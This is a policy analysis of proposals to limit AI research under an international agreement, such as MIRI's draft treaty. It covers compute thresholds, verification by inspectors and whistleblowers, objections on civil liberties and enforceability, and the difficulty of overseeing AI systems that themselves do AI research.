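The drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for it. Steady progress would force governments to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Progress can also jump, as it did with the transformer, and the next jump might come with little warning. Finally, someone might develop a workable approach to AI that does not rely on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The drafters think such alternatives would probably need far less computation,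 so an agreement based on chips could not contain them, and neither could a fabrication pause.

The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for distributed training outside monitored sites, or for evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips and their components
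- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Restrictions on chip research would keep designers from using a fabrication pause to prepare much better chips for when production resumed.

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. A Research Controls division would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which scientists could do under monitoring, and "banned" research. Member countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, so a company could not escape the rules by hiring someone in one country to operate chips in another.

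A list of approved methods connects the research rules to the limits on training. Anyone planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The code could use only techniques on the list, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of illegal research. Someone who secretly invented a better method on a few chips could not use it on a large monitored cluster. The technical body could approve exceptions for safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including runs above 10^24 FLOP.

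Further training of existing models has a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, so governments cannot stop people from using them but could still prevent large improvements to them.

Some algorithmic progress would continue under these limits. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission, and the list of restricted research would not cover prompting, because a better prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged. The technical body would therefore test newly trained models for signs of progress. In an emergency, its director could tighten the thresholds or the research rules immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

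### How inspectors would check on researchers

A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on machines, so the draft relies heavily on people. Each country would have an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighboring fields, punish violations and collect reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the researchers' own governments could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct. Inspectors would also track where these people worked. Auditors would work full time inside organizations whose legal work resembled banned research.

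Research limits are practical only if they cover a small number of people. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. A broader definition could include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or the millions who know the basics of the field.

Whistleblowers would fill some of the gaps. The draft would protect people who report illegal research or hidden data centers, void any nondisclosure agreements that prohibit such reports, and offer them and their families asylum. It does not offer money, because countries might see a reward as paying their citizens to defect. Scher is more open to rewards and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion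 since 2010.

Countries could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. But the coalition's governing council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each request unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The two would depend mainly on their intelligence agencies and informants to check on each other.

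Scher's paper catalogs 28 ways to verify research limits. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects, and automated review to work best for known companies. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the system had been given all the relevant code and that nobody could fool it.

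Fear of punishment might matter more than any inspection. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would shrink to about 12 percent. A hundredfold fall in the compute needed for a dangerous model would then take 42 years instead of about four. If effort fell only by half, it would take a little over eight years. Even a ban that was often broken could therefore delay such a model by years. But Scher calls the estimate speculative, and a government's secret project might employ the researchers who matter most.

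### Why the draft leaves chips running

The MIRI draft would not pause fabrication outright. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked every one, and the council could limit yearly output to replacements and modest growth. Only factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop. The drafters mention a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if tracking or anti-smuggling measures prove unworkable, which would add a fabrication pause to the draft's research limits.

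Owners could also keep using existing chips to run existing models in monitored buildings. This would preserve the benefits of today's AI and give countries a reason to join. The drawback is a short breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build superintelligence after abandoning the agreement. If the coalition dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, the drafters think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. They don't think dismantling is clearly worthwhile, because they expect monitoring to work. They also note that the longer breakout time depends on algorithms not improving, so the coalition would still need research limits.

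A fabrication pause would leave existing chips in place but stop the supply from growing. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that starts cheating at the beginning of an AI pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it starts two years in, it needs less than six, because it has more compute. Cooperation stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. A fabrication pause would prevent the growth in compute that causes this failure. The model leaves out improvements in methods during a pause, which would shorten the catch-up time in much the same way.

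### Why late limits are weaker

Governments can in principle find and seize chips, but they cannot make people forget a method. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett of MIRI, rates 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, alongside the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, but losing track of existing chips as only "difficult" to reverse. A government that started late could recover some of the chips, but it could not restore the safety margin that algorithmic progress had already removed from its training limits.

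Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett bases this on estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year, or 1.7 to nearly 8 in six months. The highest rates apply to matching existing models, so the conclusion is most convincing for an agreement meant to keep a known capability from spreading. If the aim is to slow the most advanced models, and methods improve only threefold per year, a training limit with a tenfold safety margin would last about two years.

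Governments could respond to some new methods without banning the research behind them. If distributed training let people combine many small clusters, for example, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. These measures would make monitoring more intrusive, and Barnett warns that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks. No similar measure would help if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model.

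### The case against research limits

Knaan Harpaz mainly objects that nobody can control the spread of ideas, papers and code. Supporters of research limits reply that frontier research still takes rare skills and a lot of computing power. Most researchers want legal, respectable jobs, and a government that recruited many of the best for a secret program would have trouble hiding it. Countries have restricted dangerous research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when private citizens produce it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also cites a center that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work after the Cold War.

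Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties are imperfect precedents for limits on AI research. Nuclear bombs need uranium or plutonium, and chemical weapons need factories, so inspectors have something physical to look for. But a new training method may be a few lines of code, and researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate. The treaties also have gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built nuclear weapons. No country has used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a short-notice inspection. Cryptography may be a closer comparison because, like a training method, it consists of mathematics and code. The United States controlled it as a military technology until 1996, and every smartphone now uses it.

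Another objection is that research limits would burden science and civil liberties, since a ban on teaching and publishing would restrict universities. American courts have never settled whether the "born secret" rule for nuclear information is constitutional, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. Scher's catalog includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices without personal phones, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

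MIRI's drafters accept that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk but think the alternatives are worse. If methods kept improving, governments might have to monitor ordinary people's computers, whereas under the agreement they would mostly monitor a few thousand specialists. The drafters also argue that, without an agreement, superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivaled power. Only people who think someone could soon build and control a superintelligence will find this second argument persuasive. The first argument is relevant to any long pause, but only if the research ban works well enough that governments don't end up monitoring home computers as well.

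The boundary of restricted work is also unclear. The draft targets methods that "dramatically reduce" the compute needed, but a dozen improvements of 10 percent each would triple efficiency. Many methods also have harmless uses. FlashAttention, for example, makes almost any transformer faster to train, including one for medical research. The draft leaves such cases to the Research Controls division. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, as they do for clinical trials, but accepts that it is hard to predict where research will lead. Regulators might therefore ban far more than necessary, or might let gradual progress continue.

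The AI Futures Project's Plan A would rely on openness instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* sums up the appeal in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Regulators would not have to guess in advance which research is dangerous, and rivals could check one another's work, but secret projects could read the results too.

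The case for research limits is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one. If most past efficiency gains depended on growing training runs, methods would improve more slowly once the runs stopped growing. A chip freeze of a year or two might then work without research limits and their drawbacks. But MIRI's drafters doubt that even five years would be enough to make superintelligence safe, and slow progress adds up over decades. At 1.5-fold per year, 20 years of research would cut the compute needed more than 3,000-fold. Slow average progress also would not rule out a sudden jump or a new approach to AI.

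### When AI systems do the research

Most of the replies to these objections assume that people do the research. Inspectors can keep track of a few thousand experts, but a company can copy an AI researcher as many times as its chips allow. Scher sees one advantage in AI researchers, since monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But copies are hard to find, especially if the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware. A secret project would also need only chips and a capable model, so it would not have to recruit experts who might reveal it.

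Automating AI research would also undermine the decision to leave existing chips running. The MIRI draft allows people to run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research much. The draft acknowledges that checking what a model is doing is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. AI companies have since handed a growing share of their research to models. IFP, an American think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation. It also reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination.

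Inspectors could require chips to run only approved models, or use software to scan prompts and answers for forbidden research. Scher objects that users can disguise what they are doing, and that current techniques for removing a model's research skills are not robust. The closest precedent for controlling what a chip may run is copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record. Scher also describes rules that would keep developers from building models with research skills, such as capping computer code at 5 percent of training data and capping scores on tests of AI research.

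Those rules would come too late for models that already exist. *The Closing Window* points out that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove a developer has deleted every copy. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few are enough to run it. A fabrication pause would limit how many copies could run at once, but it would not stop any of them from doing research. Under the MIRI draft, owners must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. If inspectors could not tell ordinary use from AI research, that rule would shut down much of the AI the drafters wanted to keep available.
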